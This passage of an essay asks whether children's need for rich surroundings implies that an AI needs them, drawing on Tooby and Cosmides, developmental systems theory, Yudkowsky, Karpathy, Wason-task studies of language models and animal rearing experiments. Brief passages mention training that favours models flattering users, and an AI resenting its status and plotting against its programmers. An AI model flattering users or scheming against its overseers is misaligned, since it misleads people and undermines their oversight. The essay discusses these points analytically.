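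The story also suggests why a richer environment need not help. Twenty more wobbling cushions would make the table more varied, but the well-tuned shot would miss them all. Replacing the steady cushion with a slightly different one would ruin the shot.

Children respond to things that vary, such as the local language, so development can't depend only on what never changes. Tooby and Cosmides reply that whether the world is stable or variable depends on which features one considers. Languages differ from place to place, but for a very long time nearly every human child has grown up among people who spoke one. Selection could therefore build a mechanism that relies on the presence of a language and takes the particular one as input. They call this an open behaviour program, a term from the biologist Ernst Mayr. A closed program gives the same result despite ordinary variation in surroundings,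 and some facial expressions of emotion may come from closed programs.

### Information kept in the world

Tooby and Cosmides also claim that genomes have evolved to "store" some of what development needs in the structure of the world. The quotation marks are theirs, and nobody literally put the information there. A genome can leave out whatever the surroundings have always supplied, as long as it builds a creature that will use it. On the pool table, the player doesn't need a way to make the ball change direction partway, because the cushion does that.

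Their list of what the environment supplies runs from gravity, plants and the three dimensions of space to mothers, social groups and language. A child who wants to know whether something is dangerous can look at the face of a companion who already knows. This works only if companions have informative faces and the child tends to look at faces and take them as information about the world. If Tooby and Cosmides are right, children need company partly because it supplies some of what the human genome leaves out.

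Tooby and Cosmides therefore give upbringing a large role. They write that environmentalists "have been completely correct about the importance of environmental input" in explaining human behaviour, and that people engage with the variable features of their surroundings more richly than any other known species. Humans have evolved to expect other people and to rely on them. Tooby and Cosmides reject the idea that more evolved structure means less openness to the environment, writing that evolved structure "does not constrain; it creates or enables".

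Word learning is one of their examples. A child who hears "cup" while somebody points at one could take the word to mean the handle, the porcelain, the tea or that particular cup. Children usually assume that a new word applies to the whole object and to others of the same type. If a child had no such assumptions in common with the adults around her, their pointing would tell her very little. More built-in structure thus lets more of the culture in. (Smith and Gasser's work suggests that children learn at least some of these assumptions from experience, so this example is weaker than the alligators.)

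### What every claim about an environment leaves out

If an environment's effect depends on the design of the mind in it, a claim about the environment alone is incomplete. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish coherent from incoherent environmentalists. A coherent environmentalist describes the evolved mechanism, names the features of the environment it responds to, and explains the resulting behavior. An incoherent one says that people are violent because their culture taught them to be, without explaining what makes people learn violence from their culture. An account that attributes violence to evolution is just as incomplete if it doesn't describe a mechanism or what triggers it.

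By this standard, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and the linguist Noam Chomsky, usually regarded as opposites, were both environmentalists and believers in innate equipment. Skinner thought people were born with general mechanisms that make rewarded behaviour more likely, while Chomsky thought they were born with a mechanism specialised for language. In both theories, the innate mechanisms need an environment to work on.

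The same test is useful for claims about artificial minds. The claim that an AI needs play is incomplete until someone specifies what in the AI would turn play into skill. The design by Dupoux and colleagues passes because it specifies the learning systems and how each changes with the environment. Corwin's virtual world fails because he described the surroundings in some detail and hoped that a mind would develop in them.

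A simple mechanism can pass the test, though. The argument from alligators and pool tables shows that some design must connect an environment to its effects, but not that the design must contain hundreds of specialised parts, since a simple, general learning rule also determines how its surroundings affect it. Tooby and Cosmides recognise this, and follow the anthropologist Donald Symons in saying that the real disagreement is about how general the evolved mechanisms are. They argue separately for specialised mechanisms, chiefly on the grounds that a learner without them would face a combinatorial explosion of possibilities. Someone could accept everything they say about royal jelly and still think that a general learner with enough varied data would become intelligent.

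### The charge that the plan is in the genes

The best-known criticism came from the developmental psychologists Lickliter and Honeycutt. In *Developmental Dynamics* (2003), they accused evolutionary psychology of assuming that genes contain a program for the organism, complete before development begins, and that the environment merely triggers it. They called this view "preformationistic", after the old idea that an embryo is a finished creature in miniature. Their evidence included a 1990 sentence by Tooby and Cosmides in which "the organism blindly executes the programs it inherits" and treats its surroundings as inputs.

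Lickliter and Honeycutt favour developmental systems theory, which treats genes as one of many resources for development, none of which controls the process. For example, birds have a crest of bone in the leg that connects two of the larger bones. The embryo's own movements help to form this crest, even though it seems clearly genetic. When experimenters prevented chick embryos from moving inside the egg, the crest did not form.

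Lickliter and Honeycutt also describe inheritance without changes in DNA. A female rodent that develops in the womb among mostly male siblings is exposed to more testosterone than usual. She grows up more aggressive and later produces litters with more males than females. Her daughters therefore develop among brothers too, and the pattern continues. Lickliter and Honeycutt conclude that offspring inherit a whole developmental system, which includes genes, temperature, diet and other members of the species.

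Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett replied to Lickliter and Honeycutt in the same issue of the journal with *The Second Law of Thermodynamics Is the First Law of Psychology*. They said that every biologist already knew that genes and surroundings interact. Jacob and Monod had won a Nobel Prize some forty years earlier for showing how lactose in a bacterium's surroundings switches genes on and off. Lickliter and Honeycutt had also cited reef fish that change sex when the males in their group disappear, an example evolutionary psychologists had been teaching for two decades. Tooby and Cosmides had said in 1990 that evolution stores information "in both the environment and the genes", and in the reply they called the developmentally relevant environment a second system of inheritance. Some of it, such as the properties of light, passes to the next generation without copying errors.

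On this point the reply is convincing. The 1992 chapter had made much the same claim about inheritance, and both sides use the way a reptile's sex is determined as an example. The chick's leg fits the pool table analogy very well. Embryos have always moved inside their eggs, so selection could favour a design that relies on this movement to form the bone.

Tooby and colleagues also objected that developmental systems theory makes no predictions, because "everything interacts with everything" is compatible with any result. Lickliter and Honeycutt had denied that anyone can specify an organism's form before it develops. Tooby and colleagues replied that the 1918 edition of *Gray's Anatomy* correctly describes tens of thousands of details of billions of people born since. They argued that such order needs an explanation, because useful arrangements of matter are vastly rarer than useless ones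 and physical systems drift towards disorder. If each person came from a unique web of interactions, as Lickliter and Honeycutt had written, each would be a monstrosity. People turn out well because much the same genes and surroundings have come together many times before, and selection has discarded the combinations that failed.

*Gray's Anatomy* shows only that anatomy is predictable. A developmental systems theorist can explain this by saying that the whole system recurs, including movements and temperatures. A chicken anatomist can predict the crest of bone without supposing that the genes contain a plan of it. Lickliter and Honeycutt had already said that the developmental system provides stability as well as variation.

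The reply's examples of successful research are more informative. They include findings about human reasoning and a study of voles by the anthropologist Steven Gaulin. His voles spent their whole lives in cages 4,000 times smaller than a vole's normal range, yet they found their way as well as their wild-caught parents. Barrett, Tooby and Cosmides had also compared German children with children of the Shuar, a people of the Ecuadorian Amazon. By the age of five, Shuar children have seen animals hunted and killed hundreds of times. Yet both groups learned to reason about predators and prey at the same ages. These results count against the idea that more experience always produces more ability. They don't show that experience is unnecessary, because the voles could still walk around their cages and the German children had presumably met predators in stories.

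### What the two sides still dispute

Lickliter and Honeycutt (2003), in *Developmental dynamics and contemporary evolutionary psychology*, answered that evolutionary psychologists often refer to the genome but do not study it. The philosopher Adam Hochman (2013), in *The phylogeny fallacy and the ontogeny fallacy*, thinks this remark points to the real weakness. He notes that only one of the five published replies mentioned the critics' main charge. He accepts that evolutionary psychologists do not believe genes fix the outcome, since they expect different surroundings to produce different results. But he thinks the charge of preformation "sticks", because a program has to contain its instructions before it runs.

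Nobody has found such a program by reading a genome. Geneticists know how a stretch of DNA specifies the building blocks of a protein, but they have no code that leads from DNA to a whole trait, such as jealousy or a sense of direction. Evolutionary psychologists instead infer the program from the problem it would have solved. Hochman objects that they then treat an explanation of why a trait would have been useful as an explanation of how it develops. His example is a reflex that male rats need for mating. It depends on the activity of certain genes in the spinal cord, which depends on the mother licking the pup's genital area. She licks males more than females because a chemical in the males' urine attracts her. The reflex appears so reliably that someone might assume a genetic program for it, but that assumption would not explain the role of the licking.

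This objection is weaker against the pool table analogy, because a shot can be well tuned to a cushion without containing a map of its own path. It is stronger against the sentence from 1990, in which Tooby and Cosmides say that a developmental mechanism "embodies a specification" of the response to each possible state of the environment. That is harmless as a description, since any physical object responds in some way to whatever happens to it, and an observer can write the responses down as a rule like D. But the object need not contain the rule, and a wine glass, for example, contains no instructions for breaking. Whether an embryo contains anything like instructions is a question for biologists, and the argument about selection doesn't depend on the answer.

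Hochman is just as critical of the other side. Lickliter and Honeycutt describe natural selection as a filter, which removes unsuccessful organisms but can't create new ones, and they want psychologists to study how each generation sets up the development of the next. Hochman replies that one could trace how a dark-skinned man's skin developed, and how every ancestor's did, without learning that the family would probably be pale if it had lived long enough in a place with little sunlight. That requires knowing what selection favoured and why. Selection explains why nearly all the players at the pool table now use the same direction, even though it didn't invent any of the directions.

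The argument has continued, but neither side has moved much. In *Evolving Evolutionary Psychology* (2022), Narvaez, Moore, Lickliter and colleagues object to a more recent claim by Tooby and Cosmides that people have what philosophers once called innate ideas, such as "mother", "cheater" and "snake". They say that every such concept has to form during an individual's development. They also accuse evolutionary psychologists of treating genes and environment as separate contributions that add together. The second charge is unfair to the 1992 chapter, which rejects any such separation. Other researchers proposed an evolutionary psychology that takes more account of development, but in *How deep do we have to go to rehabilitate evolutionary psychology?* (2022), Moore, Witherington and colleagues replied that the changes did not go deep enough.

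Both camps think the effect of royal jelly or a mother's smile depends on the learner. The developmental systems theorists go further than Tooby and Cosmides and doubt that anyone can describe what a child brings to an environment separately from the environments that have already shaped the child. If they are right, an engineer who wanted to give a machine a newborn's equipment could not find it all in the human genome, because some of it comes from nine months in the womb.

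## The argument from human design to minds in general

Tooby and Cosmides drew their conclusions from animals, whose designs all come from natural selection. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, extended them to minds in general, that is, all possible minds, however produced. (SL4 was discussing this "DGI paper" in the month Corwin posted his question.) He adopted their account of evolution and concluded that humans "are not good examples of minds-in-general". If so, an engineer may learn very little about how an AI will develop by studying how children do.

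### One point in a large space

Yudkowsky describes the human mind as suited to hunter-gatherer life and running on huge numbers of slow nerve cells, which fire at most about 200 times a second. Natural selection has no foresight, so it builds complicated equipment only when each step is useful at the time. Our ancestors therefore accumulated a great deal of specialised equipment before general intelligence evolved. An engineer can plan many parts together, so an AI need not develop in the same order. It might start with a crude general intelligence and become more complex afterwards.

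He also explains why people overlook the design they share. Suppose a working eye needs five separate genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and one person in five carries each gene. Only one person in 5⁵, or 3,125, would have a complete eye, and a better lens would be useless to almost everyone. Selection can therefore build complex equipment only from parts that nearly everyone already has, so nearly everyone ends up with the same equipment. People compete over the small differences that remain, and they notice those instead of the shared design.

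In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar case in *The space of minds*, contrasting animals with language models. He describes animal intelligence as one small region in a large space of possible intelligences. Natural selection gave animals drives for survival, status and reproduction, much brainpower for dealing with one another, and a tendency to explore and play. Language models are shaped mostly by imitating human text. Developers then train them to solve sets of problems, and choose between versions partly by how many people keep using them. Compared with natural selection, this process does less to favor concern for a tribe's survival and more to favor flattering users.

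Both writers give good reasons to expect artificial minds to differ from human ones, but they don't show which traits will differ. Yudkowsky admits that "two points are not enough to draw a curve" and that there was only one point at the time, but he is still confident that humans are not a central case. A single example can't show how unusual it is, so his confidence must rest on what he knows about evolution. That knowledge makes it likely that some human needs are peculiar to humans, but a need for varied experience could still be common to every capable mind.

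### The lever and the machinery

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2008 essay, which opens with a scene from a television show. A starship captain pries off the lever that lets an alien ship pass through solid rock and takes it back to his own ship, which can then do the same. Yudkowsky thinks people who hope to make an AI kind by raising it in a loving family are making the captain's mistake. Loving parents are the lever, and they operate machinery that evolution built into the child. People notice the effects of parenting because it varies from home to home, but they overlook the machinery because every child has it.

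His main example is an animal that grows a fur coat in cold weather. This animal has more built into it than one that grows a coat in all weathers. Both need the equipment for growing fur, but the first also needs a way to detect cold and to start growing fur in response. Someone who watches the first animal might still conclude that the cold made the coat and that genes had little to do with it.

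Yudkowsky's 2008 essay is mainly about kindness, which he had already treated at book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), including a section headed "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait". In the essay, he argues that an AI designed to make as many paperclips as possible would still want to make them after a happy childhood. He also thinks it would be easier to build an AI that is kind whatever happens than one that becomes kind only if its parents are kind, for the same reason that the all-weather coat is simpler.

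An AI can make paperclips without being kind, so there is no reason to expect a kind upbringing to make it kind if it lacks the right machinery. But it needs knowledge and skill to make them well, and it must get these from somewhere. To reach a conclusion about intelligence, the argument must therefore also claim that children need rich surroundings because of something peculiar to humans, and not because learning requires them.

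### Testing the premises

With that claim added, the argument has four premises:

1. The effect of an environment on a mind depends on the mind's design.
2. Natural selection produced the design that makes children need senses, company and play.
3. An artificial mind will lack that design unless its makers deliberately build it in.
4. Children's need comes from peculiarities of their design, and not from anything that learning itself requires.

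The conclusion is that children's need for a rich environment is no evidence that an AI needs one to become intelligent.

Hardly anyone disputes that an environment's effect depends on the mind's design. In the comments under the 2008 essay, a reader who had once worked in AI asked whether everyone could at least agree that a grown AI will depend on the environment in which it was raised. Yudkowsky agreed, but preferred to say that it will depend on how its programmers made the child AI depend on its environment. These statements are compatible, because the reader was thinking of how two copies of a program would differ if they grew up in different places, while Yudkowsky was thinking of the design that someone must supply before the environment can have any effect.

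A later online dispute raised a similar question about neural networks. An AI researcher argued that, for a sufficiently capable AI, nurture (the training data and procedure) matters more than nature (the hardware, the basic learning algorithm and the type of network). A critic replied with the example of an AI program that wanders around a family home until it finds a chess set, then plays against itself for ten years. The program has grown up in a loving family but has learned only which chess positions are good. The researcher answered that this program is less of an AI than a language model is, because it could not cope across many environments. The critic thought this was circular, since only programs that already resembled people in important ways would count as AIs.

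The chess program shows that a good home isn't enough to produce general intelligence, but not that a broader learner could do without one. The critic's subtler example was a network that learns by predicting what comes next in video of a household. It would learn when people tend to say that they are hungry. If it also had its own hunger signal, it would learn to ignore it, because the signal wouldn't help it predict the video. A child in the same kitchen learns to ask for food. Both get the same information from the kitchen, but they learn different things because they learn for different purposes.

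The fur coat example supports the bolder claim that a mind which responds more to its surroundings must have more built into it. Another reader of the essay pointed out an exception. A program that multiplies any two numbers is simpler than one that multiplies any two except 6 and 13, even though it handles more pairs. Similarly, a short general learning rule might respond to far more environments than a long list of special responses. The fur coat may therefore be a poor model for learning in general, though it is a good one for a child's response to affection.

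Natural selection produced the design of human children, but even if it gave them their need for company, that doesn't show whether minds in general need company or only minds like ours. For example, selection built human bodies to need both energy and vitamin C from food. Every animal needs energy from food, but most mammals, including dogs and cats, make their own vitamin C. People need it in their food because their distant ancestors lost the ability to make it, as happened in only a few lineages.

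The premise about deliberate building is less plausible now than it was in 2008, when Yudkowsky asked whether programmers were really going to write, line by line, the code that would make an AI resent its low status and plot against them. A reader objected that programs often do things that nobody wrote into them. The developers of a language model write no code for resentment, but the model learns to imitate resentful people because they appear in its training text. Karpathy qualifies his own argument in a similar way. He calls language models humanity's "first contact" with intelligence that isn't animal, but says the contact is muddled because the models learn from things that humans made.

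Even so, a model can learn to talk as if it had a human need without having that need. For example, it can learn from novels how lonely children speak and still do arithmetic just as well without friends. The premise is therefore still reasonable in a weaker form, in which an artificial mind has a particular human need only if its construction or training supplies one. Unlike Yudkowsky's version, this one requires us to look at how a particular AI learns before dismissing a need.

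### Ancestry or the task

The main objection to the argument is to its premise that children need a rich environment because of peculiarities of their design. The need might be more like the need for energy than the need for vitamin C. Perhaps anything that learns must meet varied cases, or try things and see what happens, because it has no other way to find out what it needs to know. An AI would then share the need even though it shares none of our ancestry. Some evidence already supports this objection. The game-playing agents of Cobbe and colleagues had no evolutionary past, but they still needed thousands of different levels before they could play new ones well.

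Yudkowsky's own paper gives reasons to take the objection seriously. It treats curiosity as useful to minds in general, because a mind that learns things before it knows what they are for will often find a use for them later. The paper also warns against discarding a human feature because it looks too human. Recognising faces seems like something that only a social animal would need. But patients with damage to the brain area involved often have other problems too, which suggests that the area also helps people to acquire fine visual expertise of any kind. A designer who left it out could lose much more than an eye for faces. (He makes a similar point about senses, which early AI researchers simply assumed to be irrelevant to intelligence.)

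Karpathy's comparison also gives the objection some support. He thinks animals are under more pressure than language models to be competent at everything, because they face many tasks and active opponents, and failing at one task can mean death. A language model can miscount the letters in "strawberry" and still be used. If he is right, a varied and demanding world helped make animals generally intelligent, and it might do the same for other systems. However, his claim is about the world that shaped a species over many generations, so it leaves open how rich a single young animal's world has to be.

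Comparing distantly related animals is one way to tell the two kinds of need apart. Octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image, although their last common ancestor had no such eye. Their eyes are alike because there are only a few good ways to form an image with light. Similarly, if distantly related intelligent animals all needed a similar upbringing, that would suggest that learning requires it, whereas if some did not, the need would look more like a quirk of ancestry. Octopuses grow up without parents but still learn and solve problems, which is evidence against a general need for company.

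Animals alone can't settle the question, because they all evolved and all have bodies to feed. Artificial learners allow a wider comparison. Researchers can give several different designs the same task, with and without some ingredient of a rich environment. If one design succeeds without the ingredient, the task doesn't require it. If every design fails without it, the task probably does require it, though an untried design might still succeed. This comparison works only if the learners didn't pick up the ability from people, and a model trained on human text may have.

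### How people catch cheats

Reasoning about cheats is a good test case because evolutionary psychologists have explained it as a specialised human adaptation, and other researchers have since given language models the puzzle used to study it. The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the puzzle in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. The task is to name the cards one must turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because only a card with a D and no 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3, or only D, and about one in ten gets it right.

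People do much better when they have to check that beer drinkers in a bar are old enough. Psychologists at first attributed this to familiarity. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, proposed that people have evolved procedures for reasoning about social exchange, in which one person may have a benefit only by meeting another's condition. People use these procedures to look for cheats, who take the benefit without meeting the condition. Cosmides derived this idea from what social exchange requires. According to evolutionary game theory, a tendency to trade favours can last only if the animals that have it can spot cheats and stop helping them.

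She tested the idea with rules that her subjects could not have met before. Under one rule, a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one story, the root was a rationed privilege that required the tattoo. In another, the same rule only described who ate the root, perhaps because tattooed men lived in a different place and ate what was available there. Twenty-four Harvard students took part in each of the first two experiments, and each had four problems to solve. In the first, 75 per cent solved the problem with the unfamiliar rule about a privilege. In the second, which used private trades, only 25 per cent solved the one with the unfamiliar descriptive rule. Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides (2002), in *Cross-cultural evidence of cognitive adaptations for social exchange among the Shiwiar*, put the usual rates at 65 to 80 per cent for such social contracts and 5 to 30 per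 cent for most other rules.

People could also have got these results by reasoning more logically, so Cosmides reversed the rule to say that if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root. In the story, eating the root was still a privilege. A man who eats it without a tattoo is therefore still cheating, but he no longer breaks the rule as a matter of logic. The table shows which cards someone should turn over.

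| Card | Checking "if root, then tattoo" by logic | Checking "if tattoo, then root" by logic | Looking for cheats, with either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats the root | Turn | Leave | Turn |
| Doesn't eat the root | Leave | Turn | Leave |
| Has a tattoo | Leave | Turn | Leave |
| Has no tattoo | Turn | Leave | Turn |

Sugiyama and colleagues report that people given reversed rules routinely choose the cards that would expose a cheat, even though that choice is logically wrong. This is strong evidence that the stories don't simply make people more logical.

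Sugiyama and colleagues then took the puzzle to the Shiwiar, who live by hunting and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Their 21 subjects could not read, so the researchers replaced the written cards with photographs behind small doors. The Shiwiar chose each card that could expose a cheat 81 to 86 per cent of the time, compared with 75 to 92 per cent for Harvard students. They also chose irrelevant cards 29 to 48 per cent of the time. The researchers had predicted such choices, because people who have never sat tests are not used to ignoring interesting information.

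Sugiyama and colleagues argue that abilities people pick up through general learning usually vary between cultures, so this similarity points to an adaptation. But the Shiwiar trade favours too, and a general learner might reach the same result wherever people can cheat. The similarity would then come from the task. Sugiyama and colleagues reply that people do as well with completely unfamiliar contracts as with familiar ones, so a lifetime of practice seems to add nothing. This is evidence against the idea that people learn each rule separately, but they could still learn a general idea of cheating in early childhood. Cosmides notes that her experiments do not test how the procedures develop.

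The evidence from other animals is also hard to interpret. Sugiyama and colleagues say that social exchange is rare among animals but occurs in species from vampire bats to baboons. This suggests that selection can produce it more than once under the right conditions, and game theory implies that each such species needs some way to deal with cheats. So even if the human procedures are an evolved specialisation, they may solve a general problem that any mind that trades favours could face.

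### A rival explanation

The psychologists Cheng and Holyoak had already proposed that people learn a general pattern for permissions from experience. In one of their experiments, 61 per cent of subjects solved a problem with a bare rule about an action and its precondition, compared with 19 per cent for a problem with a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that subjects had the permission rule explained to them twice, in different words, but got no such help with the other rule.

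Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, made a deeper criticism. They think most people choose cards without reasoning their way to an answer. People work out what the rule implies, starting with whatever comes to mind most easily, and stop when the rule seems relevant enough. Then they pick the cards that bear on those implications. To get the right answer, they have to think of the combination the rule forbids, such as a D without a 3. A story about a privilege brings the forbidden combination to mind, because people can easily see why it matters if a man eats the root without a tattoo.

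This explains a result unrelated to social exchange. When a rule says that a card with a D does *not* have a 3, about 60 per cent of people choose correctly. The rule now mentions both parts of the combination it forbids. Sperber and colleagues predicted that a suitable rule and story would produce correct answers on any subject, and they confirmed this in four experiments with purely descriptive rules.

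Sperber and colleagues also think the usual mistake is less foolish than it looks. Suppose someone turns over only the D, and believes the rule unless that card breaks it. Let p be the probability that the D has the wrong number on its back and q the probability that the 7 has a D on its back, and assume the two are independent. This person judges the rule correctly if the D breaks it or if neither card does, which has probability p + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − q + pq. If p and q are both one half, the person is right three times in four. They say the success rate is higher still in more realistic problems.

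The argument continued for years. In *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, Sperber and Girotto answered a reply by Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, applied the relevance account to both descriptive rules and rules about what people must do. Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, proposed explaining relevance itself by how much information a card would provide.

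The relevance account explains more of the results, since an ability specialised for detecting cheats wouldn't help people with problems about letters and numbers that contain the word "not". It can probably explain the reversed contracts too, if the story rather than the rule brings the cheat to mind. But why cheats come to mind so easily still needs explaining, and evolved abilities might be the answer. Sperber and colleagues don't believe in a blank slate either. They allow that understanding speech may be a specialised ability, and may draw on other specialised abilities when the subject requires them.

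### The same puzzle for language models

Language models never evolved in groups that traded favours, but they learn from text written by people who did. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave several models and a group of people new versions of Wason's puzzle in which they had to choose exactly two cards. Some rules described realistic situations and others were arbitrary. Most of the people did no better than chance on either kind. The slowest 15 per cent, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance only on the realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than the people. They also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, though the difference was statistically clear in only three of the five models.

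Lampinen and colleagues found a similar effect in arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Both people and models too often called an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. Most such arguments don't involve social exchange, so Lampinen and colleagues suggest that one general explanation might replace the special one about detecting cheats. This is reasonable, but their version of Wason's puzzle compared realistic rules with arbitrary ones. Cosmides had held that realism was not what mattered, so the comparison doesn't test her theory directly.

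Abe, Ozeki and colleagues came closer in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote 80 descriptive problems and 80 deontic ones, which concern what somebody must or must not do, and gave them to nine models whose weights anyone can download. One deontic rule required a nurse to wear gloves if there was spilled blood. All nine models did better on the deontic problems, by 5 to 45 percentage points depending on the model and the instructions. Without worked examples, the larger of OpenAI's two models solved every deontic problem and 70 per cent of the descriptive ones. The smallest model, one of Google's, solved 17.5 per cent of the deontic problems and 12.5 per cent of the descriptive ones. Many of the models' mistakes resembled the common human one of picking the cards that the rule mentions and overlooking the word "not".

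These results look very much like the human pattern, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The nurse's gloves are a precaution, and she gets no privilege in return for wearing them, so the problem has no cheat in Cosmides's sense. The descriptive rules also joined unrelated things, such as odd numbers and capital letters, whereas the deontic rules made sense, and this alone may explain why the models did better on the deontic ones. Cosmides avoided this by giving the same strange rule a meaningful story in both versions. Abe and colleagues mention an earlier study, Seals and Shalin (2024), in which models tended to do better on social rules than on non-social ones, but by less than one would expect of people. Reversed contracts would be a better test, because a model that detects cheats would then give a different answer from one that follows logic.

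Lampinen and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why models share the human pattern, if they do. The first is that models copy the way people reason, mistakes included, from their training text. Human evolution could then still be the ultimate source of the pattern, which would have reached the models through writing instead of genes. The second is that people and models each arrive at the pattern because it helps them with what they do. People mostly reason about familiar and believable situations, and models mostly predict text about such situations, so both do better when the subject matter guides their conclusions. The task would then explain the pattern, much as it explains the lens of an eye.

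The existing results can't separate these explanations, because every model in both studies learned from human writing. Lampinen and colleagues suggest changing what models learn from and what their training rewards. One could, for instance, let artificial agents trade with one another without ever seeing human data, and test whether they look for cheats. If they did, the ability would not depend on human ancestry, even indirectly through text. The language models already show that a learner can come to handle rules of conduct better than arbitrary ones without being cheated in childhood, though it may need to learn from text written by people who were.

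## What rearing experiments and deprived childhoods show

Experiments on young animals test more directly what a childhood must contain. Researchers have raised kittens, rats and chicks without one element of a normal upbringing and recorded what failed to develop. A failure could mean that every learner needs that element, or only that this species has evolved to rely on it.

The distinction between experience-expectant and experience-dependent development helps tell the two apart. Greenough, Black and Wallace (1987), in *Experience and Brain Development*, based it on how connections in the brain form. In the experience-expectant kind, the brain grows more connections than it can keep, and the activity caused by experience determines which ones survive. In a newborn rat, for example, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre, but within two weeks only one of these connections remains.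 In the experience-dependent kind, new connections form in response to an event. This can happen at any age, because events such as discovering a new source of food come at unpredictable times.

The surplus connections seem to form on a set schedule. Guinea pigs are born with their eyes open, and their brain cells already have many of the tiny spines on which connections form. Newborn mice have far fewer, but they reach a similar density at about two weeks old, when their eyes open.

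A machine would have an experience-expectant need only if its design or training had prepared it for a particular input. Experience-dependent needs are harder to avoid, because any learner has to get facts about its surroundings from somewhere. Greenough and colleagues warn that the two processes can occur together and may not cover every case.

### Kittens with one eye closed

In the early 1960s, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of young kittens and later reopened it. The reopened eye saw very badly, because the other eye had taken over most of its share of the visual cortex.

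Later work on monkeys showed how the takeover happens. In a normal adult monkey, signals from the two eyes reach the cortex in alternating bands about 0.4 millimetres wide. The two eyes' territories overlap at first, then both shrink until the bands are sharp. If one eye is closed, its territory shrinks further than normal.

Closing one of a kitten's eyes does far more lasting harm than closing both, because the two eyes compete for the same brain cells. A simple lack of varied input is unlikely to explain the difference, since a kitten with one open eye sees much more than a kitten with none. A neural network trained with one of its two cameras covered might also come to ignore that camera, but its developers could uncover it and restart the training.

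The timing of the sensitive period is also specific to cats. Kittens raised in the light are most sensitive to the closure of one eye in their first two months, and hardly at all after three or four. Kittens raised in the dark were still highly sensitive at six, eight or even ten months. Seeing therefore helps to end the sensitive period, which age alone does not end.

Other experiments changed what the animals saw. Some kittens saw only stripes at one angle, and afterwards their brain cells responded most strongly to lines near that angle. Cats raised under a flashing light, which turned the world into a series of still pictures, had far fewer cells that responded to movement. These results look more relevant to AI, because a network that had to learn about lines from pictures would also do badly if the pictures contained only vertical ones. But kittens are born with some of this selectivity.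 When their eyes open, nearly half the cells in their visual cortex already respond most strongly to certain angles or directions of movement, though the cells gradually lose this selectivity without patterned light.

So the kittens needed information about lines and movement, and they needed it by a certain age. These two needs are easy to confuse. Any learner without built-in knowledge of lines and movement would also need the information, but the age limit comes from how cats' brains develop.

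### The kitten that was carried

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether seeing was enough for kittens to learn to guide their movements by sight. They raised ten pairs of kittens largely in the dark and put each pair in a lighted carousel. One kitten could walk around, and its movements carried its partner along in a small box, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, the kittens that had walked avoided an apparent drop and stretched out their paws as a surface came near. The carried kittens did neither at first, but after two days of moving freely in the light they did as well as the others.

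Held and Hein measured whether kittens could use sight to guide their own bodies. That is narrower than the claim the experiment is famous for supporting, that perception depends on action. The carried kittens had seen plenty, but they never got to learn how the view changes when they move their own legs. They may also have paid less attention, since nothing depended on where they looked.

A robot that had to learn to steer itself would need the same information. Unlike a kitten, it could learn from another's movements, using recordings from an identical robot that store its motor commands alongside the pictures.

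It is hard to say which kind of development this was. Nearly every kitten walks, so a cat's brain could well be prepared for that experience. Greenough and colleagues suspect that infants produce some of the experience their brains are prepared for, for instance by kicking. But the carried kittens caught up so quickly that they seem to have lacked some ordinary learning rather than missed a critical period.

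### What "enriched" means for a rat

The psychologist Donald Hebb raised rats as pets at home and found that they learned mazes better than laboratory rats. Later researchers usually compared three ways of housing rats. Some rats lived in groups of about a dozen in a large cage, with toys that the researchers changed every day. Others lived in pairs or small groups in ordinary cages, and the rest lived alone.

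The rats with toys generally did better on complicated tasks. In the upper part of the visual cortex, they had about 2,000 more connections per nerve cell than rats kept alone, an increase of 20 to 25 per cent. Rats with company but no toys fell in between, usually closer to the solitary ones. The general effect is fairly reliable. Macmillan's *Experience affects brain development*, a textbook figure, reports that rats with company and toys developed relatively more cortex than solitary rats in 14 of 16 repetitions of one experiment.

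To check whether the toys merely made rats more active or less stressed, Chang and Greenough cut the connections between the two halves of rats' brains and covered one eye with an opaque contact lens during maze training. Each eye of a rat sends most of its signals to the opposite half of the brain. Hormones or exercise would have affected both halves, but after the training some nerve cells had more branches in the half opposite the uncovered eye than in the other half.

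Variety and activity both seem to matter. In another experiment, rats whose cages contained a maze that kept changing had heavier visual cortices than solitary rats, and rats with a simple maze that never changed fell in between. Rats that lived in small cages inside the large one could see the toys but not reach them. Like the carried kittens, they could not act on what they saw, and they showed little benefit when tested in mazes.

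Greenough and colleagues avoid the word "enriched" because the large cage imitates only parts of the wild and is rich only compared with the "humdrum life of the typical laboratory animal". The experiments therefore show that severe deprivation harms rats, but not whether a rat with a normal life would gain from more toys, or at what point further variety would stop helping. Some abilities survive deprivation, such as the sense of direction in Gaulin's caged voles.

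This is experience-dependent development, and it continues in middle-aged rats. Greenough and colleagues think the most likely reason rats from the large cages perform better is that they know more and can use that knowledge in new situations. If so, the experiments are good evidence that a learner benefits from varied information, but they do little to show that it needs toys or companions, because an AI could get the knowledge in another way.

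The effect of an experience still depends on the species. *Psychobiology of plasticity* describes a 1994 finding that birds from species that store food have a larger hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, than birds from related species that don't. This was true only if the food-storing birds had had the chance to store and recover food.

### The children of the Bucharest institutions

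Studies of children in orphanages go back more than a century. According to *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, they generally found that children adopted later had lower IQs. But families may have chosen the healthier or brighter children first, which would produce the same pattern even if the orphanages did no harm.

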